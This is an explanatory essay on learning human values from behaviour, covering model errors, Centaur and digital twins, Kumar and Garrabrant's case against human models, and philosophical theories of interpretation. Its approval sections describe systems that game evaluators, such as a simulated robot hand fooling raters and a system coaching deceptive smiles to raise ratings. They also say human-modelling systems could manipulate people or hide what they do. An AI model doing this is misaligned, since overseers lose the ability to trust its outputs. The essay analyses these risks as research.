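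A simple model has one number, θ, for how much more the person values cake than salad. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the best fit is θ = 0.85, which gives cake a probability of 70%. A flexible model adds a free bias bᵢ for each setting, so the log-odds of cake in setting i are θ + bᵢ. It can fit all ten choices almost perfectly, with a large positive bias wherever the person ate cake and a large negative one wherever they ate salad. If it gives each recorded choice a probability of 99%, the likelihood of the record is 0.90, compared with 0.002 under the simple model.

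Then the person faces the same ten settings again. The flexible model predicts that the person will repeat each earlier choice and is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The simple model predicts cake every time and is right 70% of the time. Researchers usually compare such models by negative log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual choice, with the sign reversed. Lower scores are better, and giving a probability of 50% to each of two options scores 0.69. In the second round the simple model scores 0.61. The flexible model scores 1.94, far worse than even odds, because it gives a probability of 1% to the person changing their choice, which happens 42% of the time.

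With a thousand visits to each setting, the flexible model would no longer overfit. It would put θ + bᵢ close to 0.85 in every setting, and its predictions would match the simple model's. But θ would still be unidentifiable, meaning that no number of visits could determine it. The person may value cake 0.85 more than salad and have no biases, or may value salad 2 more than cake and have a bias of 2.85 towards cake in every setting.

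Both models would be misspecified if the person picked cake whenever they had skipped breakfast and neither model had a variable for breakfast. As with the missing temperature in the drinks example, data from more visits wouldn't help, but a model that included breakfast would do better.

| Error | More data of the same kind | A richer model |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Helps | Usually makes it worse |
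| Unidentifiability | Doesn't help | Doesn't help, and may add explanations that fit equally well |
| Misspecification | Doesn't help | Helps if it includes what was missing |

Making a misspecified model more flexible can correct it, but also gives it more ways to overfit and more ways to explain the same behaviour.

When a model fails in a new setting, it can be hard to tell which error caused the failure. Steinhardt uses the close correlation between margarine consumption and the divorce rate to show that a good predictor need not be a cause. A reader of his post replied that the correlation looks like a coincidence found by searching through many statistics, which would make it overfitting. Another reader pointed out that even a well-specified model can do well on familiar cases and badly on altered ones if it has too little data. Collecting more of the original data and refitting the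 model is a reasonable check, since this should reduce only overfitting.

### Early stopping and regularisation

The flexible dessert model has eleven adjustable numbers and is fitted to ten observations. With the right training, neural networks predict new data very well, even though they often have far more parameters than their task requires and might be expected to overfit badly.

Engineers use two techniques to limit overfitting. In early stopping, they set aside part of the data and test the network on it during training. The network's predictions on this part improve at first and later get worse, and the engineers keep the version that predicted it best. In regularisation, they add a penalty to the training objective, for instance on large parameters, which reduces accuracy on the training data but improves predictions on new data. A large network with regularisation can outperform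 any smaller one without it, so a richer model doesn't always overfit more.

If engineers start with a large human model full of possible biases and regularise it, the values they infer depend on what the penalty assumes. In the dessert example, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared biases gives, with plenty of data, θ = 0.85 and every bias at zero. It settles on this answer only because it assumes that biases are small, and it would give the same answer for the person who prefers salad by 2 and drifts towards cake everywhere. Penalising θ instead would give θ = 0 and a bias of 0.85 in every setting, which describes someone with no preference. All three descriptions predict cake 70% of the time, so held-out data can't be used to choose between them.

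Early stopping has the same weakness. Suppose training starts with every number at zero and repeatedly changes each one in proportion to how much changing it would improve the fit. All ten settings contribute to the change in θ, but only one contributes to the change in each bias, so θ moves ten times as fast. Training ends with θ at 0.77 and each bias at 0.08. With a hundred settings, θ would end up at 0.84. The split between what the person values and how they err therefore depends on how many settings the observer happened to include.

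Both techniques reward better prediction, so they can't distinguish between the dessert models, which already predict equally well. A penalty on the length of the program doesn't separate values from mistakes either, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Designers could try to penalise models that explain people in ways no human would recognise. Human ideas of what counts as wanting something or making a mistake are loose, so this penalty would have to be far more complicated than a sum of squares, and designers would probably have to learn it from people's judgements. They would then need a way to stop the learned penalty from overfitting.

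Another hope is that a network trained only to predict people will also learn to represent their values. Language models trained to predict the next word learned to answer factual questions, and designers needed only the right prompt to get the answers. But designers can check an answer about a date against the known date, and they often have no known answer for checking what a model outputs about what someone really wants.

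### New people in familiar experiments

Roboticists have faced a version of the choice between simple and flexible models. A robot that works beside a person can treat them as a black box and learn directly what they do in each situation. Or it can guide its learning with the assumption that the person is pursuing goals, which researchers call a theory of mind. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) compared the two approaches, including cases where the robot's theory of the person was wrong. Theory-of-mind methods needed much less data and worked better when the situations changed, but black-box methods did better with enough data.

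Psychologists now have enough data to try the black-box approach on a large scale. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers collected about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. They wrote out each session as text, with the instructions first and then every stimulus, choice and result in order. They kept the parameters of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fixed and trained additional ones equal to 0.15% of the total. They scored the model only on the words that recorded a participant's choice.

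For each experiment they trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from the training data. These are the negative log-likelihoods:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
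| The domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 64% would score 0.44, and one that gave every actual choice 57% would score 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues had one to compare. These results are good evidence against ordinary overfitting, because learning accidental features of the training participants would not have helped Centaur predict other people's choices.

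The participants were new to Centaur, but before each prediction it received all the choices that the participant had already made in that session. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this way of testing also puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, since psychologists normally fit them to each participant separately. The training data contain little about differences between participants, such as age or personality, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the data are strongly biased towards educated people in rich Western countries.

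### Known people and new questions

Centaur predicts participants in general, but a system that helps one man with his budget needs a model of him. Researchers usually build a digital twin, a language model that imitates one real person, by giving the model that person's answers to a long survey or interview. They then ask it new questions.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews the early results, which looked impressive. People don't answer consistently, so researchers divide a twin's accuracy by how accurately people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the twin scores 0.85. Twins based on interviews scored 0.83 on a general social survey, but only 0.66 on economic games. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74 on the survey. A second project, Twin-2K-500, surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves and reported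 a score of 0.88.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a much harder test. They invited the original respondents back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and asked each person's twin the same questions. The studies included 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its prompt. Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 scores 0.83.

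| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.75 is only modestly better than the 0.63 that random answers reach. Once the model had the demographic facts, the hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who score high also score high. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics alone might answer 3 for both, while twins built with the extra answers might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair is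 in the right order.

The twins' answers varied less than the people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no information about anyone than to the people's own answers. Peng and colleagues describe the twins' answers as shrunk too far towards the base model. This is the opposite of overfitting, and an excessive penalty on individual differences would have the same effect. A designer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss it, because an answer near the middle of the scale is rarely far wrong.

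Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do substantially better, and the best configuration reached a correlation of 0.23. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, though Peng and colleagues suspect this was partly due to Centaur's older base model or the format of their questions. The interview study reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure just by giving the common answer to questions that almost everyone answers the same way.

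*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern when models used people's writing to predict their answers to personality questionnaires. Average errors were often low, but in many cases this was because the predictions stayed near the population average or the model's own default. GPT-4 came closest to predicting individuals' answers, but only for some traits.

Digital twins may perform better when designers give them a narrower task. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that learns which survey answers matter for a given task, and in which direction. The test combined 30 respondents with 20 products, all new to the system. As the paper states, the evidence supports transfer only within the task of predicting reactions to prices.

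### New tasks

Some of the experiments left out of Centaur's training data were more like the training experiments than others. The test with a new cover story replaced the spaceships in the training data with magic carpets but kept the same underlying game. In the test with a new number of options, participants chose between three sources of reward. That number fell between those in the training data, which included games with two options and games with more than three.

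The most distant of the three was a set of logic questions from a law school admission test. Binz and colleagues had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. Training on other experiments still helped, but the score of 1.65 is equivalent to giving people's actual answers a probability of only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. Binz and colleagues report good results on six other types of experiment outside the training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

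Namazova and colleagues tried another task that Centaur had not trained on, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Participants use feedback to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule later changes without warning. A psychological model designed for this test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur took the test itself, it made far more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one. The result fits the pattern from robotics, in which a theory of the person helps most where data are missing, although this is only one test.

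*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment, continuing a story about someone in a psychology study. On this view, the spaceships, carpets, card games and logic questions only vary the story, and Centaur may keep getting better at finishing such stories without becoming a general theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same method would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not a human produced them.

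Binz and colleagues partly answer the second point. In economic games, Centaur predicted the moves of human players 64% of the time, but those of an artificial agent with matched statistics only 35% of the time. People are also better at predicting human players than the artificial agent. This suggests that the trained model is specific to human behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the same method could have fitted the artificial agent if trained on that agent's data.

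### New kinds of situation

Once a value learner starts to help people, it changes what they know and can do, so regularities in their earlier behaviour may stop holding. Steinhardt would call a fitted model good if it predicted behaviour well across many such hypothetical situations, but he admits that designers rarely have data from them to train on.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the description of the situation at all. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and altered the text in three ways. They deleted the instructions in one version, deleted everything except the sequence of choices in another, and in the third replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, whatever else the text contained. A model that followed this order would have matched people badly.

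Centaur's predictions got worse in all three versions, so the deleted text had helped. But Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial cues, such as how often people repeat their last answer, and suggest that it has overfitted.

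Overfitting may be the wrong name for this. If people do tend to repeat themselves, the cue reflects a real tendency and helps to predict new participants, as Centaur's results on held-out people suggest. The cue becomes unreliable when the situation changes so that people stop repeating themselves. The misleading instruction is also an imperfect test, because the rest of the text still showed a participant pressing other keys, which is good evidence that this participant was not following the instruction.

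Namazova and colleagues show how a model that relies on a cue like this can predict accurately but behave absurdly. A player chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. Suppose the player notices and switches once. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first one right. If the model plays the game itself, it never switches. The error resembles the one with the 99 boring days, because the only choice the model gets wrong is the one that shows what the player was trying to do.

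They ran Centaur on this game, using choices that a standard learning model had generated. Centaur predicted those choices better than Llama did. But when it played alone, with its own earlier choices in the text, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. Llama behaved more like the learning model.

The two teams' reports on a second game are hard to reconcile. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, scored about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar extent. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left, which psychologists designed the game to measure. Centaur may match people's totals without matching the pattern of choices that produces them.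 In a third game, Binz and colleagues found that simulated players, much like people, divided into those who plan ahead and those who repeat choices that were rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts this match but notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead in the game. Critics who spoke to Science (2025) found that Centaur differs from people in other ways, such as remembering far more digits than people can and having superhuman reaction times.

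Digital twins have a related weakness. People tend to accept a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins in the study by Peng and colleagues showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but none in a new one, probably because the base model's training text included the famous result. A twin that had captured the tendency itself would have shown it in both experiments. On questions with correct answers, the twins also showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they were supposed to imitate.

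*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency directly. The researchers asked language models to predict which option people would take in a collection of gambles, such as a choice between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. More capable models generally assumed that people were more rational. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what humans do.

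They suggest that editors remove mistakes from much of the text that models learn from, which would make human reasoning look better than it is. Data on actual choices can correct this, but more text of the same kind would not. Centaur's training set included the same collection of gambles. The models in the study date from 2024, and later ones may behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models are often rational in tasks about beliefs. Their experiments tested the models' own decisions, not the models' predictions about people.

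In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed the models what someone had chosen and asked what that person preferred. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's across 47 cases. People, too, tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though they often don't themselves. If a system infers that the man with the lottery tickets simply likes lotteries, human raters may well agree, so their approval would be poor evidence that the system is right.

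### Optimising for approval

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute centred their argument against human models on approval. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it. A model trained to predict which outcomes people approve of is one of those procedures. A system that searches for outcomes with high predicted approval will find some that people want and others for which the prediction is too high.

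A small error in a model of approval can do great damage when a system uses the model to choose from many answers. Suppose the values of possible answers to a question are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The model scores 999 answers in every 1,000 exactly right, but gives the remaining one, which is worthless, a score of 11. Its average error over all answers is about 0.01. If the system generates ten answers and delivers the one with the highest score, that answer is worth 9.0 on average and scores 9.1. If it generates 1,000, the average score rises to 10.6 but the average value falls to 3.7, because the system now delivers a worthless answer 63% of the time.

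The designers would probably not have found the flaw with an ordinary test on new data, because they would miss it in nine out of ten random samples of 100 answers. Adding the worthless answers to the training data would repair this flaw, but a thorough search would then find another. The model of approval may not have overfitted at all, but the system's choice of answer fits the accidental errors in that model.

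Generating only ten answers is a form of early stopping, and the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original predictions is a form of regularisation. Both limit the damage here. But engineers know when to stop training a predictor because its performance on new data starts to fall. In this example the approval score never falls, so they would need another measure of how good the answers are. The same problem occurred on a small scale in 2017, when evaluators sometimes approved of the simulated robot hand that hovered in front of the ball. They could only have corrected their mistake by knowing where the hand actually was.

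Kumar and Garrabrant call such a measure an independent audit. They imagine an advanced AI system that designs a public transport network for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs with good supporting arguments. How far the developers should trust these results depends on whether the system was modelling the developers themselves.

Suppose every good design looks good to the developers, and so do 5% of the bad ones. A system that knows about transport but not about people produces a good design half the time. If one of its designs looks good, it has a 95% chance of being good. A second system searches for designs that will look good to the developers and picks one at random. If only one possible design in 1,000 is good, then only 2% of the designs it picks are good, although all of them look good. A real system would know about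 transport as well as people, so it would do better. But the developers' inspection would still reveal less about its designs, because the system had already used their judgement to produce them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. The higher the mark, the less it shows about how well the student knows the subject.

Some of the problem remains even when the human model is left out. Developers reject designs whose flaws they can see, change the system and try again, which also favours systems whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure much weaker, because it acts only when someone inspects a result and not at every step of the system's search.

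### The case for doing without human models

Their other arguments concern faults in a system. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a system meant to satisfy people will work against them, whereas one meant to solve puzzles will just fail to solve them. A system with a good model of human psychology is also better placed to manipulate people or hide what it is doing. If its objective includes human values, someone could gain influence over it by threatening them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be capable of suffering. It might also contain a subsystem with its own goals, though they think human models increase this risk only slightly.

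They therefore want more practical research on AI systems that don't model people. Existing work includes methods for interrupting a system safely, limiting its side effects, giving it a formal specification and containing it. They also suggest that some techniques that rely on human feedback might work instead with feedback from an algorithm unrelated to people.

They raise serious difficulties with their own proposal. People are the main source of information about which tasks are useful, and a system that can only prove theorems doesn't obviously lead to a future that anyone wants. Explicit specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. Tasks also reflect the people who set them. For example, a transport network is for human passengers, so its designer can hardly ignore what passengers are like. Copying some parts of human thought may also be the best way to get good performance.

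Avoiding human models could also mean giving up a useful kind of oversight. Having people inspect how a system reasons, as well as what it produces, could make it much safer, but a system that has to satisfy such overseers is likely to learn about them. Neither side's argument settles how the risks compare, and Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim that theirs is decisive. They conclude that developers should either model people very well or not at all, and should decide which early in a design. They note that a system trained in an artificial environment is much less likely to acquire a human model than one trained on human text and video. Developers who start from a language model have therefore largely committed to modelling people.

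## What makes a model of a mind faithful

Kumar and Garrabrant advise modelling people very well or not at all, but their advice doesn't specify what a model would have to be right about. It could be right about what a person will do, about the processes in their brain, or about what they want. Centaur's designers trained it to predict choices. A simulation of every neuron would get both the choices and the processes right, but no part of it would be labelled as a want. Designers can't judge whether a model has a person's values right until they know what fact about the person would make it right.

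### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from the way people ordinarily predict one another. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on what it is meant to do, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The intentional stance has four steps:

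1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will pursue those desires in the light of those beliefs.

By default, we assume that if something matters to people and they have had a chance to learn it, they know it. If a man watched someone load a gun, few people will accept that he didn't know it was loaded. We also assume that people want to survive, avoid pain, eat, be comfortable, have children and be entertained, and that they want whatever they think will help them achieve these things. A false belief or a harmful desire needs a special explanation. We start by assuming that people are perfectly rational and revise downwards where we have to.

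These defaults can favour one of two explanations that fit behaviour equally well. The man who drives without a seat belt presumably wants to survive, so he has probably not thought about the risk. The lottery player is more likely to enjoy the draw than to misjudge the odds, because entertainment is on the list and a mistake about the odds would need explaining, at least if they are printed on the ticket.

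Dennett also imagines Martians who don't need the stance because they can predict people by calculating the movements of every particle. A Martian and a human listen to a woman on the telephone. She hears that the caller is bringing the boss to dinner within the hour, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles from the house. The human's success without these calculations would look like magic to him.

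The Martians also fail to see that a broker ordering 500 shares could have placed the same order with countless other finger movements, even though they foresee every movement he makes. Dennett concludes that beliefs and desires are objective patterns in behaviour, visible only from the intentional stance. On his account, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from that stance has beliefs.

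Dennett does not count a lectern as having beliefs, even though it stays exactly where it would stay if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. We already knew that it would stay put, and invented the beliefs to match, so they add no predictions. The greedy explanation of the cake eater, that they want exactly what they do at every moment, fails for the same reason. But even the correct account of a person's desires fails this test if the observer already knows the person's complete policy, because nothing is left to predict.

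### Teaching a system to see people as people do

There is an argument that value learning has to reproduce the intentional stance:

1. Wants and mistakes appear only in a description of a person as an agent. A description of the person's atoms could predict every action without labelling any of them a mistake.
2. A system has therefore learned a person's values only if it models the person roughly as people model one another.
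3. Any model flexible enough to represent human values can also predict people in some other way.
4. Training for accuracy alone does not favour the human way.

If all this is right, no model of humans would learn values simply by being trained to predict. Designers would have to reward a system for interpreting people as other people do.

Dennett's imagined Martians can predict people from physics alone, but they have unlimited computing power. Dennett argues that for complex systems the intentional stance, which predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires, is often the only practical method, so a predictor with limited resources might come to use something like it. But Centaur appears to rely on cues such as how often people repeat their last answer, which suggests that there are alternatives that need less computation.

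Even a predictor that treated people as agents could mistake their errors for what they want, or the reverse. Millhouse (2021) suggests that a physical system really has a pattern, such as a set of beliefs, when a short program can compute that interpretation of the system. This should count against interpretations that need a long list of special cases. But Armstrong and Mindermann found that reversing both the planner and the reward function hardly lengthens the program, so program length alone can't show whether someone loves or hates cake. However, their result concerns programs that reproduce behaviour, while Millhouse's criterion applies to the whole physical system, including a person's brain.

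A system probably doesn't need to model people as we do, because it could predict them in one way and separately learn how other people would describe them. Language models can already do some of this, since GPT-4o's guesses about what people preferred closely matched human guesses. Such a system would also copy human errors, including the habit of assuming that others choose rationally. It would learn what the lottery player's neighbours think he wants, which leaves open whether there is any further fact about what he wants.

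### Inner states or the best interpretation

On one view, whether someone holds a particular belief is a fact about the inside of their body that an outsider can only guess at. Dennett compares it to whether they have a virus. You either believe that there is milk in the fridge or you don't, and a sufficiently advanced science of the brain could find out even if you refused to say. One version of this view holds that each belief is a brain state with parts that correspond to the words of a sentence. Dennett expected some version of this to prove correct, but warned that it was far from certain. The success of the intentional stance is evidence of a pattern in behaviour, and it would take a separate discovery to show that the brain contains a matching pattern.

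If preferences are inner states, value learning has a correct answer even where behaviour can't reveal it. Examining the lottery player's brain might show that he overestimates his chances. But scientists would first have to decide which states count as wants, and that requires assumptions too. Steinhardt and Evans point out that neuroscientists could study what happens in a pilot's brain before he hits back at an attacker. Software that labels actions in a video lacks that information but still has to decide whether the blow was deliberate or a reflex. An algorithm that learns values from these labels can't correct them, because it never observes his mental processes either.

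On the other view, asking what someone wants is more like asking whether they have style or talent. The philosopher David Lewis (1974) gives a precise version of this view in *Radical Interpretation*. Suppose we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, but nothing about his mind. Radical interpretation is the task of working out from these facts what he believes, wants and means by his words. Lewis wanted to explain how physical facts settle mental ones, not to propose a practical method. His answer was that an interpretation is correct if it best fits a set of common-sense principles.

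Four of Lewis's six principles mainly concern language. The other two are rationalisation and charity. The rationalisation principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, so that his action is among those with the highest expected utility. The principle of charity requires the interpreter to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want. Lewis admits that "ought" here means by the interpreter's own standards, and defends this by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

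Lewis prefers a form of charity that allows for differences between Karl's life and ours, rather than a crude one that gives him our own beliefs and desires wherever possible. It assumes that Karl learns from evidence roughly as we do, so his beliefs should be close to those we would have formed from his experience. It also assumes that he roughly shares our basic values, so his desires should be close to those we would have if we held his beliefs. The match is only approximate because upbringing can change how people reason and what they like.

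Together, the two principles exclude the degenerate explanations that a preference for simplicity could not. Rationalisation excludes the cake eater who always takes the worse option, but it allows one who wants nothing, because every option then ties for best, and one who always wants to do exactly what they are doing. Charity excludes both, because our own desires are nothing like theirs.

Charity also makes the lottery player's past relevant. If he grew up hearing about winners and never saw the odds, we might have made the same mistake in his place, but if he is an actuary, we probably would not. Suppose an interpreter concludes from his history that he is nine times as likely to enjoy the draw as to misjudge the odds. Both explanations predict the same choices, so watching him every Friday for a lifetime would leave the ratio at nine to one. The answer depends entirely on his history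 and the interpreter's standards, which makes charity a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann proved necessary.

### Whether the problem has one correct answer

Lewis accepts that some people's desires have no single best description. A compulsive thief's desires, for example, may be so confused that no interpretation fits all of Lewis's principles perfectly. But if someone proved that two conflicting interpretations could both fit them all perfectly, Lewis would conclude that a principle was missing.

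Donald Davidson, whose account of radical interpretation Lewis discusses, was more relaxed about competing interpretations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, quote his view that there are many equally acceptable ways to interpret a person, and report that he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Those scales describe the same temperature in different units, so the comparison works only if the interpretations lead to the same advice. In the cake eater's case they don't, because what a system should serve depends on the interpretation.

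Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations could both describe real patterns, but thinks that radically different ones are not a practical concern for anything as complex as a person. He cites an analogy with codes, where the longer a text is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions. The analogy holds only if the key is much shorter than the text. If the key can be as long as the text, a coded message can be read as any message of the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner is a key of this kind, because it contains the person's entire policy.

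Requiring people to be rational rules out many such keys, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that it can still leave beliefs open. Lewis and Davidson both relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which preferences, like the choices in the umbrella example, determine only the product of an event's probability and its value. Suppose a woman called Karla considers two possibilities:

| | Probability and value, version 1 | Probability and value, version 2 |
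|---|---|---|
| Snow in London and a successful career | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.55 and 0.18 |
| Snow in Copenhagen and a successful career | 0.40 and 0.80 | 0.56 and 0.57 |

The products are the same in both versions, apart from rounding. All of Karla's preferences are also the same if everything else she cares about is changed to match. Her choices therefore can't show which possibility she thinks is more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the other theories avoid this problem only by demanding more consistency than ordinary people have, or by using information that a radical interpreter couldn't obtain. They assume there is a fact about what Karla believes, so they count an interpretation that doesn't settle it as a failure.

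Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds a constraint by interpreting Karl as a member of a kind. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In every working calculator of that model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in memory. It means the same in the faulty one, even if the fault stops the state from playing its usual role. Likewise, Karl may want fame even if nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people. A system could use this idea to treat some of a person's unusual behaviour as a fault. But the result depends on whether the system compares the person with all human beings or with a narrower group, and Lewis concedes that there may be no right choice.

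Lewis suggests that if several interpretations are equally good, we could accept only what they have in common. This would give a value learner something to act on, because the man would rather pay less for the same ticket whether he enjoys the draw or misjudges the odds. But whether to discourage him from buying it depends on which interpretation we use, and on this view that question may have no correct answer.

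Some philosophers reject charity altogether. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn (1986) argues that if interpretation were charitable by nature, as Davidson thought, nobody could raise the sceptical worry that our beliefs about the external world are false. People do raise it, so he concludes that we can attribute beliefs without charity. If he is right, a designer who uses charity is making a choice, and cannot defend it as part of what having a belief means.

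### Preferences that form when someone asks

Both views are easier to apply if the person had a definite preference before anyone asked. In an example from Dennett, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Nobody wants a particular number of beans, but people often have to state their desires more precisely than they hold them when they put them into words. Once the customer has named a number, they may want exactly that many, if only to be true to their word.

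Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways a person's judgement, has a similar effect on the prices people offer, as in the experiments with social security numbers that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. Suppose a shopper offers $10 for a bottle of wine plus 20 cents for each unit of a two-digit number they have just read, which comes to $12 after reading 10 and $28 after reading 90. A model that treats this effect as random noise will infer a value for the wine that depends on which numbers the shopper reads, about $20 if they are spread evenly from 0 to 99 and about $12 if they are all below 20.

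If preferences are inner states, the shopper may have a true price that the number distorts, and designers need to learn how to correct for the distortion. If preferences are part of the best interpretation of the shopper's behaviour, there may be no exact price to find. The shopper would gladly pay $5 for the wine and refuse to pay $100, but any price between $12 and $28 might be an equally good answer.

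The order of questions raises the same difficulty. Suppose a woman agrees to daily exercise reminders when an assistant asks about them first, but declines them if it first asks how tired she is. Her complete policy includes both answers. The tiredness question may have reminded her of something important or merely put her in a bad mood, and the policy doesn't show which, so someone has to decide which order gives the answer that counts.

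### Whose standards a system should use

Charity relies on the interpreter's standards, and interpreters differ. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would each interpret Karla differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that interpretations also differ between cultures, such as those of Americans and Indians. Dennett accepts that two cultures might attribute quite different desires to the same person. He replies that how well each account predicts that person is still an objective matter. But if both predict equally well, a system that has to help the person must still choose between them.

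A neutral standard would avoid the choice. Dennett thinks the intentional stance works because people evolved to believe and want what they ought to. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related proposal, which treats apparent biases as sensible uses of limited brainpower in the environments where our ancestors lived. They doubt that anyone could carry it out and, like Christiano, object that people's goals differ from what evolution optimizes for.

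Designers could use their own standards, but a designer who disapproved of gambling would then build a system that treated every lottery ticket purchase as a mistake. The majority's standards would be less arbitrary, but would count many unusual tastes as faults. A system meant to help one person has the most reason to use that person's own standards. The lottery player might say that he would regard buying tickets as a mistake if he had the odds wrong, which would give the system a reason to check whether he has them wrong.

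The system also has to infer his standards, which can change. Like some participants in the experiment with gambles, he may defend a choice and then call it irrational after hearing an argument. If the system supplied the argument, it helped create the standard it now applies. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a definition of manipulation that might exclude some cases. By their definition, a system manipulates or overrides a person's preferences when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their reward function very badly. But applying this definition requires knowing the reward function, so the definition can't help us choose the standards for inferring that function.

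### What a person's values refer to

Even if a system used the right standards, it would still have to connect a person's values to the things in the world they are about. Suppose a woman wants her friend Sam to be happy. He is miserable, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but hides it so well that she would put him at 8. A system could get him proper help, which would raise his happiness to 7. She would then learn the truth and lower her estimate to 7. Or the system could coach him to smile more convincingly, which would leave him at 2 and raise her estimate to 9. A system that learns from her ratings of how Sam is doing will choose the coaching, even though she wants him to actually be happy.

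In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world. The woman can only infer Sam's happiness from his face and voice, but she cares about the happiness itself, not her estimate of it. The general difficulty, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem, is to find out what in the world, or in an AI system's model of the world, corresponds to the variables in her model, and what "corresponds" means.

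Some of her choices would show that she wants more than reassurance. She might ring Sam's sister to check on him, or refuse an offer to be happily deceived. But her choices reveal much less about what she wants for people she can't affect. Wentworth points out that someone can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet, even though nothing they do depends on it. De Font-Reaulx concludes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that an AI system must predict most of what people care about from a limited sample.

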